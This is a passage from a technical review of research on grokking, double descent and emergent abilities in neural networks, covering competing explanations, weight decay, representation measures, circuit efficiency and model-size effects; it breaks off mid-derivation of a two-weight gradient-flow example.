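Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps and varied the embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol. For a range of settings, as either training steps or embedding dimension increased, test loss fell a little, rose steeply around the point where the networks fitted the training set, and then fell again. After 400,000 steps, small networks had fitted the training data without generalizing, while larger ones had also generalized. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking and present their result as its first demonstration.

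The small early bump in test accuracy also fits the model, because the zero-division rule behind it is a heuristic that applies to very few equations. The three-pattern model doesn't reproduce the fall below chance on the other equations. Davies and colleagues suggest this happens because, for a fixed nonzero dividend, every divisor gives a different answer. If the training set contains 5/7, no test equation that starts with 5 has the same answer. A network that has learned to associate 5 with the answers it saw in training will therefore guess wrong on the test equations that start with 5.

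### Does size act like time?

Experiments confirmed the prediction of model-wise grokking, but this doesn't establish the broader claim that the same patterns develop in a similar way as model size and training time increase. The experiment shows similar-looking curves, and other accounts, including the effective-complexity hypothesis, also treat a bigger network as equivalent to longer training. In the abstract of the 2022 workshop version, Davies and colleagues claimed only to have confirmed "some implications" of their hypothesis.

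Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, write that the duality between size and time "remains to be empirically verified". They also observed model-wise grokking on addition modulo 113 with small training sets, but not with larger ones. This modestly supports the duality, because ordinary grokking over time also disappears when data are plentiful.

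*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured the speeds instead of assuming them. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo each of ten primes between 97 and 139, using half of each division table for training and ten random seeds per setting. They defined generalization time as the number of epochs until accuracy on the held-out equations reached 99%. To measure memorization time, they trained an identical network on the same number of examples with random labels, which it could only memorize, and counted the epochs until it fitted 99% of them.

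Memorization time and generalization time both fall as networks grow, but over much of the range memorization time falls far faster. In Song and Ye's fits, memorization time is roughly proportional to exp(15.5f), where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training labels would fill, and generalization time is roughly proportional to P^(−1.11), where P is the number of parameters. They estimated the capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. If doubling the network takes f from 0.4 to 0.2, memorization becomes about 22 times faster and generalization only about twice as fast. Small networks therefore generalize before they have time to memorize, and their training and test accuracy rise together, while larger networks memorize first and then grok.

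The network size at which the two times cross correlates closely with the size at which grokking becomes consistent across seeds (rank correlation 0.988 over ten primes), although it overestimates that size by about 48%. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye then trained on larger primes and found a handful of exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Roughly predicting this unexpected disappearance of consistent grokking is better evidence for competing speeds than fitting a curve after the fact. The evidence is limited because ten primes is a small sample, the offset changes with the training settings, and the generalization time includes any memorizing the network does along the way.

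By these measurements, network size resembles training time only for some lengths of training. With p = 97, the labels would fit in about 39,000 parameters, but the fitted times cross at about 150,000 parameters and 190 epochs. If researchers stopped every network before 190 epochs, small networks would have fitted nothing, medium ones would have only memorized, and large ones would have generalized, which is model-wise grokking. If they trained for longer, the smallest networks able to fit the data would already have generalized, so no network size would show memorization alone. The two studies used different settings, so the 190-epoch figure doesn't carry over to the networks of Davies and colleagues.

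### Label noise helps one curve and hinders the other

Epoch-wise double descent on photographs usually needs wrong labels, while grokking occurs with entirely correct ones. Label noise hinders grokking. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy about as quickly. Replacing up to 1,000 answers had little effect on generalization, but replacing more narrowed the range of training-set sizes at which the networks generalized at all.

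The formulas of Davies and colleagues have no term for noise. With g = 0 for the overfitting pattern, the formulas give a dip whenever overfitting follows a useful heuristic, whether the labels are right or wrong. Taken literally, they predict double descent on clean photographs. Both Nakkiran's and Stephenson's experiments found none there, and Pezeshki and colleagues did not test that case.

A defender can answer within the model by questioning the assumption that g = 0. In modular division, memorizing 5/7 doesn't help with 5/8, so a memorizing pattern generalizes badly even when every label is correct. Memorizing a correctly labeled photograph of a frog does help with similar photographs. If the overfitting pattern in the double-descent example has g = 0.7, test accuracy rises from 0.70 to about 0.80 when the pattern develops. A dip appears only if g is below about 0.54. Wrong labels would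 then matter for photographs because they make memorization harmful, whereas memorization in arithmetic doesn't help even with correct labels. Davies and colleagues don't make this argument, and it would need a measurement of g in a real network to count as evidence.

Kubo and colleagues' objection to accounts based on learning speed also applies to the three-pattern model. The model's preference rule lets a network generalize well while still fitting its wrong labels, because the slow pattern decides test answers and the overfitting pattern keeps training accuracy at 100%. But the rule builds in this outcome without explaining it.

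### Weight decay blocks one slow pattern and speeds up the other

In the ResNet experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues, moderate weight decay removed the second descent by keeping the network from learning its slow features. On arithmetic tasks, however, weight decay makes the network learn the slow solution sooner. If both curves come from a slow, preferred pattern, the same intervention should affect them in the same way. Davies and colleagues note the contrast and speculate that in grokking, weight decay helps the network learn the better solution by hindering memorization.

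Weight decay has a large effect on grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied weight decay in a four-layer fully connected network trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. The study ran three seeds per setting for up to 400,000 steps and measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

| Weight decay λ | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
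|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | Memorized only | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training data | – |

The last column is nearly constant, which matches the rule Liu and colleagues derived, that grokking time is proportional to 1/λ. Too little weight decay seems only to postpone grokking in Manir and Rupa's experiments, though they conclude that it prevents it. The same rule would put the delay at λ = 0.00001 at over two million steps, far beyond their limit. Doubling the best value of λ stopped the network from fitting even its training data, though they allowed only 60,000 steps for that. Their transformers, which used a different optimizer, grokked at every λ from 0.1 to 5, but the delay did not shrink steadily as λ increased.

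A single weight in linear regression shows how one penalty can have opposite effects. As before, x is the variance of the feature, w* the best-fitting weight and γ the learning rate. With weight decay λ, the weight moves toward w* · x/(x + λ), and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − γ(x + λ). If a useful signal lies in a feature with x = 0.01, then λ = 0.1 keeps its weight at 9% of w* however long training lasts, so the model never learns the feature properly, as in the ResNet runs.

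Now suppose a feature doesn't vary in the training data but does vary in the test data, and that its weight starts at a large random value. Fitting the training data doesn't change this weight, so the weight adds error to the test predictions until weight decay shrinks it. With γ = 0.1, halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps at λ = 0.001 and about 690 at λ = 0.01.

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay of strength λ. When λ is small, training first reaches the overfitted solution it would have found without weight decay, and eventually reaches the solution with the smallest weights that still fits the data. The preference for the second solution and the delay in reaching it both follow from the training rule, whereas Davies and colleagues have to assume such a preference and delay. The proof doesn't extend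 to noisy labels, which the paper leaves as an open question. With noise, according to the paper, its techniques may need a λ that isn't arbitrarily small, because too little weight decay can prevent generalization entirely.

So the "slow pattern" may be two different things. In double descent it is a weight that has to grow, and weight decay holds it back. In grokking it is a solution with smaller weights, and weight decay pushes the network toward it. The theory of competing circuits starts from the same idea. The three-pattern model has no variable for how much weight a pattern needs. Adding one would let weight decay either hold back or favor the slow pattern, but then we would also have to explain why patterns need different amounts of weight.

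Weight decay can't be the whole source of the preference either. Davies and colleagues' networks grokked with λ = 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.001, which in the standard form of their optimizer would shrink the weights by only about 0.4% over 400,000 steps. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, and their networks also grokked.

### What a shared explanation is worth

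The three-pattern model has twelve adjustable numbers, four for each pattern, plus the choice of which pattern to prefer. That is more than enough to produce a curve with one dip, so the model's ability to produce both curves is weak evidence that it explains their cause.

Jeffares and van der Schaar make the general case in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper, using a deliberately absurd "unified theory" of double descent and grokking. They rounded the parameters of trained networks, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed that the count tracks test performance in an example of each. The pattern is real and can be found without test labels, but it is useless. Borrowing from Karl Popper, they distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which restore agreement with the data but yield no further predictions, from broad explanatory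 theories, which apply beyond the case that prompted them. They add that a complete list of a network's calculations would also "explain" any curve without revealing a general principle.

They also doubt that these phenomena matter much in practice, and write that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed so far. But they see the phenomena as useful extreme cases for testing general ideas about how networks learn.

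By that standard, the work of Davies and colleagues does better than the count of primes. They used their framework to predict an effect of model size before anyone had reported it, and the framework also fits interventions that work. As they point out, Ziming Liu and others made a small arithmetic network generalize sooner by raising the learning rate of its embedding relative to its decoder, much as Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent by slowing learning in the later layers. In both cases, changing the relative learning speed of two parts of a network changed the curve in the expected direction.

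The three-pattern model is also not the only candidate for a common account. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* tracks the complexity of a network's predictions through both phenomena, measuring it separately on training and test inputs. On that evidence, grokking may be a transition into benign overfitting, where a network fits its training data completely and still predicts well. This account involves no patterns or preferences, and its central quantity is measured from the trained network. To base the three-pattern model on similar measurements, someone would have to find the patterns inside a network and measure how fast each develops.

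## Measuring the two speeds inside trained networks

*Two Speeds of Learning* tracks two parts of a network that are easier to find than the patterns of Davies and colleagues, because almost every classifier ends in a linear layer. For an input x, the network computes

f(x) = Wφ(x)

The encoder φ is everything before the final layer, and it turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation. The readout W is the final layer's weight matrix, which turns the representation into one score per possible answer. The paper's thesis is that both parts learn throughout training, and that grokking and epoch-wise double descent appear when they learn at different speeds.

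### What the four measures detect

The first measure, the critical dimension, describes how well the representation separates the possible answers. The researchers treat the representations of all inputs that share a label as a cloud of points. They project the clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable in at least half of the projections. A low value means that the clouds stay apart under most projections, even to few dimensions, so even a crude readout can tell the labels apart.

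Suppose two clouds in a plane are centered at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, each with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses only horizontal position and gets 97.7% of points right, however far the clouds spread vertically. By the paper's formula, a classifier that projects the points onto a line tilted by 45 degrees gets 97.5% right if the vertical standard deviation is 0.2, but only 65% if it is 5. The critical dimension is higher in the second case, although the best possible accuracy is the same.

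The second measure is a set of four geometric quantities that help explain a change in critical dimension: the radius of the clouds, the number of directions in which they spread, how closely the centers of different clouds line up, and how closely their directions of spread line up.

For the third measure, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on its output with strong weight decay. If the probe does better than the network, the encoder's output holds information that the network's own readout isn't using well.

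The fourth measure is the alignment of the last-layer kernel with the labels. The kernel K is a table of similarities, in which K_ij is the product φ(x_i)·φ(x_j) of two inputs' representations. Alignment is high when inputs with the same label have more similar representations than inputs with different labels. To see what this has to do with learning, freeze the encoder and train a readout from W = 0 on n examples with squared error. If the representations average to zero and the labels are balanced, the loss initially falls at the rate

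(1/n²) × (the sum of K_ij over all pairs with the same label)

High alignment therefore means that an untrained readout would learn quickly. The researchers rescale the sum so that representations don't score higher just for being larger. The link to learning speed is exact only in this idealized case, because in a real network the encoder keeps changing and the readout is already partly trained.

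### Before grokking, the representation is already improving

In an influential 2023 account of grokking, Kumar and colleagues divide training into a lazy phase and a rich phase. In the lazy phase, the network fits the training data by reweighting features that barely change from their random starting point. Grokking begins when the network enters the rich phase and starts to learn new features. On a strict reading of this account, the critical dimension should stay flat until test accuracy rises, then drop.

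The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113, on composing rearrangements of five objects, and on sparse parity, where the answer depends on three of 40 bits and the network isn't told which. They trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each task, with three random seeds. They dated the onset of grokking to when test accuracy passed 5% of its final value. For sparse parity they used 60% accuracy instead, because guessing already gives 50%.

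In every combination, the critical dimension began to fall before the onset, so the representation was improving before test accuracy did. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training data came before the onset, as did roughly 5 to 50% of the fall on test data.

The test figures are better evidence because an early fall on training data doesn't show that a network is learning anything general. A network that is only memorizing also has to separate the training clouds. The low end of the test range, 5%, is also close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts. The evidence is weaker still for the transformer on sparse parity, which grokked in only one of three seeds. The results rule out a completely dormant encoder, at least in most of these runs, but much of the useful learning could still happen at the onset.

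Kernel alignment was higher on training data than on test data until the onset. In the fully connected network on the rearrangement task, this gap peaked around the time the network fitted its training set, then shrank toward zero as test accuracy rose. The paper concludes that the readout's learning is biased toward the training data until the representation catches up.

That conclusion goes beyond the measurement, because the readout W doesn't appear in the formula for alignment. A gap between training and test alignment means that the encoder has grouped the training inputs by label better than the test inputs. The gap does imply that updates to the readout will favor the training examples. But the encoder seems to be memorizing too, so the division into a slow, general encoder and a fast, overfitting readout is less clear-cut than f(x) = Wφ(x) suggests.

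The gap was much smaller in control runs that didn't grok. But in five of the six controls, the network also had more training data, which by itself would make training and test inputs look more alike. The exception is the transformer on modular addition, which trained on the same 60% of the addition table in both runs. Only the scale of the final layer's initial weights and the learning rate differed, so this is the cleanest comparison of the six.

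Two further results suggest that grokked networks learn something real. After training networks on addition, the researchers froze the encoders and fitted a probe to predict a − b instead of a + b. Late in training, grokked networks did better than the controls on this new task and on a variant of the rearrangement task. The critical dimension and the alignment also rose and fell together on training and test data, even in runs that grokked, while changes in training and test accuracy were often negatively correlated. Someone monitoring a training run could therefore learn more from the representation than from the accuracy curves.

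In both architectures, the clouds became smaller and spread in fewer directions. In the fully connected networks, the centers became more aligned and the directions of spread became less aligned, while the opposite happened in the transformers. The researchers take this as a sign that the architectures solve the same task in different ways. But the paper contradicts itself on whether aligned directions of spread make the clouds easier or harder to separate, so it is unclear which change helped.

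### In double descent, the representation gets worse

For epoch-wise double descent, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay, with 0, 10 or 20% wrong labels. With wrong labels, the critical dimension rose and the kernel alignment dropped while test accuracy was falling, so the representation was deteriorating. Before grokking, by contrast, the critical dimension falls.

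The probe also predicted the true labels better than the network did, on both training and test images. This agrees with Stephenson and Lee's experiment, in which double descent disappeared when they replaced the final layer's weights with fully trained ones. Both results indicate that the network's own readout used its representation poorly.

Without wrong labels, double descent and all these signs disappeared. The three noise levels are too far apart to test the threshold of about 2.5% that Stephenson and Lee reported for the same architecture.

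The paper describes a two-stage process in which the representation first deteriorates and the noisy labels then come to dominate the readout's updates. In the second stage, the representation matched the noisy training labels more closely than it matched the true labels of either the training or the test images. But test accuracy recovers in this stage, whereas a growing influence of wrong labels should make the network worse. The account therefore describes the first descent and the rise in error better than the second descent, which most needs explaining. The paper also doesn't test Kubo and colleagues' proposal that the network moves the mislabeled images into regions of their own.

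### Was the grokking on MNIST spurious?

*Two Speeds of Learning* applies the same measures to MNIST's handwritten digits, on which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking. They trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and multiplied the network's initial weights by a constant. They called both choices nonstandard and described inducing grokking with larger initial weights as "a bit artificial".

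In a replication with weights six times the usual size, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose during the long wait, so training was making the representation worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe. The paper calls this case of grokking spurious. It also reports that the network's final test accuracy was about 80%, while a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, easily reaches nearly 98%.

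The comparison with the support vector machine is weak evidence. The paper doesn't state how many images that classifier was trained on. If it used all 60,000, it had 60 times as much data as the network, which explains some of the difference between 80% and 98%. A fair comparison would train both on the same 1,000 images.

The control run has a similar problem because it used standard weights and 10,000 images, which changed two things at once. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by mapping test error against weight size and the number of images. They found that enlarging the weights raised test error while training error stayed low, and that adding data lowered test error again, even with large weights.

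*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* varied the size of the initial weights in a two-class version of the digit task. The network generalized after about 100 steps with standard weights, compared with about 100,000 with large ones. The large weights made the network's first predictions far larger than the correct outputs, which were 0 and 1, and much of training then went into shrinking those predictions.

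The verdict is probably right about the mechanism, even though the 98% figure doesn't support it. "Spurious" is a misleading word for the curve, because test accuracy on the digits did rise long after the network had fitted its training data. But the reason for the delay seems to be different from the one in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues had themselves argued that a good representation raises accuracy from guessing to 100% on arithmetic, but only from 95% to 100% on MNIST. On the digits, the network mostly has to recover from a bad start, as in the earlier one-weight example where weight decay slowly removes a large random weight.

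### Counting effective parameters

The Cambridge researchers took a different approach, which doesn't divide the network into parts. They approximated training as a long sum of small linear steps. If θ_t stands for all the weights after step t, then

f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_t ∇f_{t−1}(x) · (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

Here f_0 is the untrained network, and ∇f_{t−1}(x) measures how the prediction for x responds to each weight just before step t. The lazy account uses one such linear approximation for all of training. Recomputing it at every step allows the features to change, and this reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude in a test on two MNIST digits. This method works only when the steps are small, and it requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is impractical for very large networks.

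For a network with one output and squared error, the sum can be rearranged so that each prediction is a weighted combination of the n training labels, plus a term that comes from the untrained network. If s(x) is the list of weights on the labels, the number of effective parameters used on a set of inputs is

p = n × (the average of ‖s(x)‖² over those inputs)

where ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. A model that copies the label of one example has a single weight of 1, so p = 1,000. A model that averages all the labels gives each a weight of 0.001, so p = 1. A high count means that the predictions depend heavily on a few labels.

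The researchers counted effective parameters separately for training and test inputs. They studied double descent over model width, using networks with one hidden layer that told cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width grew, the training count rose throughout, while the test count started to fall past the interpolation threshold. The experiment did not directly test double descent over epochs.

For grokking, they used the digit task with large initial weights and a polynomial regression task from Kumar and colleagues. In both, the training and test counts diverged while test error kept improving after the network had fitted its training data. Delaying generalization further also delayed the divergence. On the digit task, they had to lower the learning rate to keep the approximation accurate, which made the grokking less dramatic.

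### What a shared signature proves

Double descent over width and grokking both show the diverging counts. The researchers measured these counts without test labels, so the match is better evidence than a resemblance between two accuracy curves.

But part of the divergence follows from fitting the training data. If a model of this form can reproduce any set of training labels exactly, then each training prediction puts a weight of 1 on that example's own label and 0 on the rest, and the training count equals n. If the model averages over many labels on test inputs, the test count is lower and the two diverge. This is close to benign overfitting, which is where both curves end, and different causes could lead to it.

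On the digits grokking task, Liu and colleagues attributed the late improvement to weight decay shrinking the weights. That can't explain the late improvement on the polynomial task, where the overall size of the weights grows during training. The counts diverge in both tasks, so the Cambridge researchers present their account as complementary to the causal ones.

The two measurements also group the phenomena differently. The MNIST digits resemble both the polynomial task and double descent when measured by effective parameters. When measured by critical dimension, they resemble double descent, since the representation deteriorates in both, but differ from arithmetic, where it improves. Whether grokking and double descent share a signature therefore depends on which quantity researchers measure.

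A difference in signatures doesn't rule out a shared cause either. The double-descent runs had wrong labels and the grokking runs did not, and wrong labels alone might explain why the representation got worse. Applying the four measures to modular arithmetic with some wrong answers, or to Heckel and Yilmaz's noise-free two-layer network, would separate the effect of wrong labels from a difference in cause. Interventions such as Stephenson and Lee's replacement of the final layer are better evidence about causes than any of these measurements, because they show how the curve changes when one candidate cause is removed.

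## Memorizing and generalizing circuits as model size grows

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, based a theory of grokking on the variable missing from the three-pattern model, the weight norm a solution needs (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for every new training example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so the norm it needs stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30, and the memorizing circuit needs 10 plus 1 for every 100 examples. They need equal norms at 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the generalizing circuit above that size and the memorizing circuit below it. Grokking also requires the generalizing circuit to form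 more slowly than the memorizing one, as in the model of Davies and colleagues.

### Evidence for a critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels. The norm those networks needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples. In networks that had generalized, the norm didn't depend on the number of examples, though it varied a lot between random seeds.

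They then took networks that had generalized after training on the full addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, which they called ungrokking. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. The theory led them to look for both effects before anyone had reported either, which counts in its favor.

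The collapse in accuracy came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay doesn't change which circuit needs the smaller norm. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, seems to disagree. In a sweep of 384 settings on modular arithmetic, nearly all networks grokked with weight decay of 1 or more, and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that generalization is suppressed below a threshold of about 1. But training stopped at 150,000 steps, and Kataria's fitted formula implies that cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes grokking take about 4.4 times longer. As with Manir and Rupa's networks, some that didn't grok may have needed more steps.

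The theory also doesn't fully explain the division run of Power and colleagues, which grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent has its own bias toward generalizing circuits, and that weight decay adds to it.

### Two lines that divide the plane

Varma and colleagues' argument does not include network size. Huang and colleagues added it by plotting training runs with model size on the horizontal axis and the number of training examples on the vertical axis. Two lines divide this plot into regions with different training behavior. One is the memorization capacity, the largest number of examples a network can memorize, which rises with model size. The other is the critical dataset size, which in their account falls with model size.

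| Region | Dataset compared with memorization capacity | Dataset compared with critical size | Behavior during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Larger | Either | Generalizes before it has fitted all the training data |
| Ungrokking | Smaller | Smaller | Memorizes and never generalizes |
| Semi-grokking | Smaller | About equal | Memorizes, then generalizes partly |
| Grokking | Smaller | Larger | Memorizes, then generalizes |

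Varma and colleagues coined "ungrokking" for networks that lose a learned ability, but Huang and colleagues use it for networks that only ever memorize.

Generalization has a different cause in progression than in grokking. A network in the progression region can't memorize everything, so the remaining training loss pushes it to find the rule. A network in the grokking region has already fitted its data, and switches because the rule needs less weight. With 3,000 addition examples, Huang and colleagues found that the weight norm rose when a network of hidden size 8 generalized and fell when one of hidden size 64 did. (Hidden size is another name for the embedding dimension.)

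### How double descent appears and disappears

Keeping the dataset fixed while the network grows means moving from left to right along a horizontal line. If the dataset is small, the line passes below the point where capacity and critical size cross. Test accuracy first improves with size, in the progression region. It then starts to drop because weight decay increasingly favors memorizing, although the training loss still pushes networks toward the rule. Past the capacity line, networks can memorize the whole dataset, which is still below their critical size, so accuracy falls to chance. Still larger networks have a smaller critical size, and accuracy recovers as the horizontal line enters the semi-grokking and grokking regions. Test error therefore shows double descent over model size.

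With a larger dataset, the horizontal line passes above the crossing point and moves directly from progression to grokking, so test accuracy only improves as the model grows. Unlike the effective-complexity hypothesis, this account predicts whether test error rises or falls near the interpolation threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used 15 hidden sizes from 4 to 100 and averaged the results over 11 random seeds.

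| Training examples | Share of the full table | Regions crossed as networks grow | Dip in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 20% | Progression, ungrokking, semi-grokking | To zero, at hidden sizes 24 to 40 |
| 3,000 | 23% | Progression, semi-grokking, grokking | Shallow, at hidden sizes 28 to 36 |
| 4,000 | 31% | Progression, grokking | None |
| 5,000 | 39% | Progression, grokking | None |

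They also predicted that a rule that is harder to learn would raise the critical dataset size, so double descent would appear at larger dataset sizes. To test this, they replaced a + b with (a + b)² modulo 113 and kept 3,000 examples. Accuracy dipped further than before, reaching zero at hidden size 24.

Huang and colleagues argue that the new task is as easy to memorize as the old one, because swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged in both. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 values, so an answer carries about 5.8 bits instead of 6.8, and a network of a given size could memorize perhaps 17% more examples. That would also raise the crossing point and deepen the dip, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule's difficulty.

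The curves in these experiments are plotted against model size. None of the four regions describes a single network whose test accuracy rises, falls and rises again during training. The theory therefore covers model-wise double descent and grokking, but it does not explain epoch-wise double descent on mislabeled photographs.

### Is the boundary set by capacity or by speed?

On this map, a network starts to memorize once its capacity exceeds the dataset. But in Song and Ye's transformers, grokking began closer to the size at which memorizing became as fast as generalizing. Adding that size to a statistical model based on capacity alone clearly improved its fit to the sizes at which consistent grokking began. Their transformers also did not grok consistently at the largest primes, which conflicts with the upper part of the map, where a large enough network should grok on any dataset.

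*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The paper studies networks that must work out a task from examples in their input. As the training data include more distinct tasks, memorizing them takes longer, while the generalizing circuit takes about as long to form as before. Above one threshold in the number of tasks, the generalizing circuit forms first. A second threshold probably depends on how many tasks the network has room to represent. An experiment that crosses only the first threshold would make the outcome look like a matter of speed, and one that crosses only the second would make it look like a matter of capacity.

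Capacity seems to matter in language models. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated how much information a model can store and compared it with the size of the training set. Test performance worsened as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. On the map, this is a move up from the ungrokking region into progression. The result supports the capacity line, but it doesn't test whether the critical dataset size falls with model size.

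Researchers also disagree about how much model size affects the speed of generalizing. Kataria found that networks grokked about four times sooner when the share of the table used for training doubled, but only about 1.2 times sooner when their width doubled. Across the whole sweep, from roughly 100,000 to 960,000 parameters, Kataria's width formula implies a speedup of about 1.5, while Song and Ye's formula would give about 12. Neither figure is likely to hold generally, because Kataria used fully connected networks and tried only three widths, while Song and Ye used transformers. The narrowest width Kataria tried, 128, is also larger than any in Huang and colleagues' double-descent experiments, so the sweep doesn't cover the range where their dip appeared.

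### Turning addition into an emergent ability

To connect the map to emergent abilities, Huang and colleagues trained networks on a mix of 3,000 addition examples and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples. The subtraction answers were random, so the networks could only memorize them. The networks ranged from one layer with hidden size 64 to eight layers with hidden size 1,024. For each size, the researchers reported the best test accuracy on addition from three runs.

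When networks had to learn random answers as well as addition, small ones hardly generalized on addition. Substantial accuracy appeared only in networks about 1,570 times larger than those that learned addition alone. Huang and colleagues explain that no circuit can generalize to random answers, so learning them keeps the network in its memorizing state. Only a network with far more capacity than the data require has parameters left for addition.

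They tested this by splitting each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into one section for addition and one for the random answers. The ability then appeared in much smaller networks.

The factor of 1,570 is rough. The number of weights in a transformer grows with the number of layers times the square of the hidden size, so the sweep spans a factor of about 2,000 in size. If the factor of 1,570 is relative to the smallest network, the jump occurs near the top of that range, and the evidence for it comes from a few large networks. Reporting the best of three runs, scored by accuracy, also makes it harder to judge how sharp the jump was.

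The spare-capacity explanation also has trouble with two of their results. One is that the amount of random data hardly changed the size at which addition appeared. If spare capacity were the limit, doubling the number of random answers should have required a noticeably larger network. Storing all 9,000 answers in the largest mixture takes about 61,000 bits, which would fit in about 78,000 parameters at Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, although that estimate comes from a different transformer design. A network 1,570 times larger than the smallest in the sweep would have nearly 80 million parameters, and one a hundredth of that size would already have about ten times the capacity needed to store the answers.

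The other is the split-layer experiment. Dividing a layer adds no capacity, but it stops the random answers from interfering with the weights that learn addition. Both results suggest that interference between the tasks, rather than a lack of capacity, held the smaller networks back.

### Other mixtures of rules and facts

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) ran a similar test and did not find the jump. They trained transformers on one-digit addition and subtraction, with and without 50 statements about capital cities, and held out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. On arithmetic alone, the smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, solved the held-out problems and every larger one failed. This resembles the left side of Huang and colleagues' map, where a network too small to memorize has to generalize. With the capital cities mixed in, no network solved the held-out problems,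 not even one with 10.65 million parameters trained for 1.5 million steps.

The result is weak evidence against Huang and colleagues, because the larger networks failed the held-out problems even without the capital cities. The small network had not really learned to add either, since it got every new addition wrong on problems with numbers up to 19. There were also only four held-out problems. With only 200 possible problems, even the full set might lie below the critical dataset size, a limit that Varma and colleagues mention for tasks with few inputs.

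*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of mixing memorization and generalization. In its mathematical model, each training example is labeled either by a fixed linear rule or at random. With enough excess capacity, a learner can both recover the rule and recall the random labels. Strong regularization, such as weight decay, can improve learning of the rule but worsen recall. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, this trade-off was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features. The paper analyzes the best solution and not the path of training, so it shows that rules and facts can coexist in one network but doesn't predict the network size at which gradient descent will find such a solution.

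*Reason to Rote* (2025) raises a different problem for the picture of two rival circuits. It examined language models that had learned reasoning tasks along with some wrong answers. The generalizing circuit appeared to be a subset of the memorizing circuit, so the models stored exceptions by building on the rule. Weakening the memorizing circuit could then damage the rule as well. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the random answers belonged to a separate task with its own symbol, so the two circuits may overlap less. Their map is based mainly on accuracy curves and weight norms, which don't show how much the circuits overlap. The abstract of the OpenReview version of their paper refers to an "interplay between memorization and generalization" and no longer mentions circuits.

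### The comparison with language-model pretraining

Huang and colleagues suggest that training a language model on text may resemble their mixed task, because the model must store many facts while it learns general skills. They did no experiments on language models.

In modular arithmetic, circuits fall into two distinct groups, one that memorizes quickly and one that generalizes slowly but needs less weight. Varma and colleagues expect text to involve many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Without a gap between two groups, the theory gives no reason to expect a sharp transition in text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) treats memorization as a prerequisite for eventually generalizing on rare tasks rather than as an obstacle.

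A model trained on too little data can also appear to be too small. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on (a × b + c × d) modulo 10. With about 8% of the possible inputs, none of ten runs generalized, which made the network look too small for the task. With 40%, the same network learned the task almost perfectly. On the map of Huang and colleagues, a series of language models trained on more text as they grow moves diagonally, so a jump in performance along the series could come from either the added data or the added parameters.

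## Why training loss stays flat and then drops

One simple explanation for a plateau in training loss could be that the network's answer depends on the product of two small weights, so changing one has little effect until the other has grown. Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits can't explain the plateau, because the network hasn't yet fitted its training data by either memorizing or generalizing.

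### Two weights multiplied together

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, outputs their product, and should output 1. Its loss is

L = (1 − ab)²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, the weights change at the speeds

da/dt = 2b(1 − ab) and db/dt = 2a(1 − ab)

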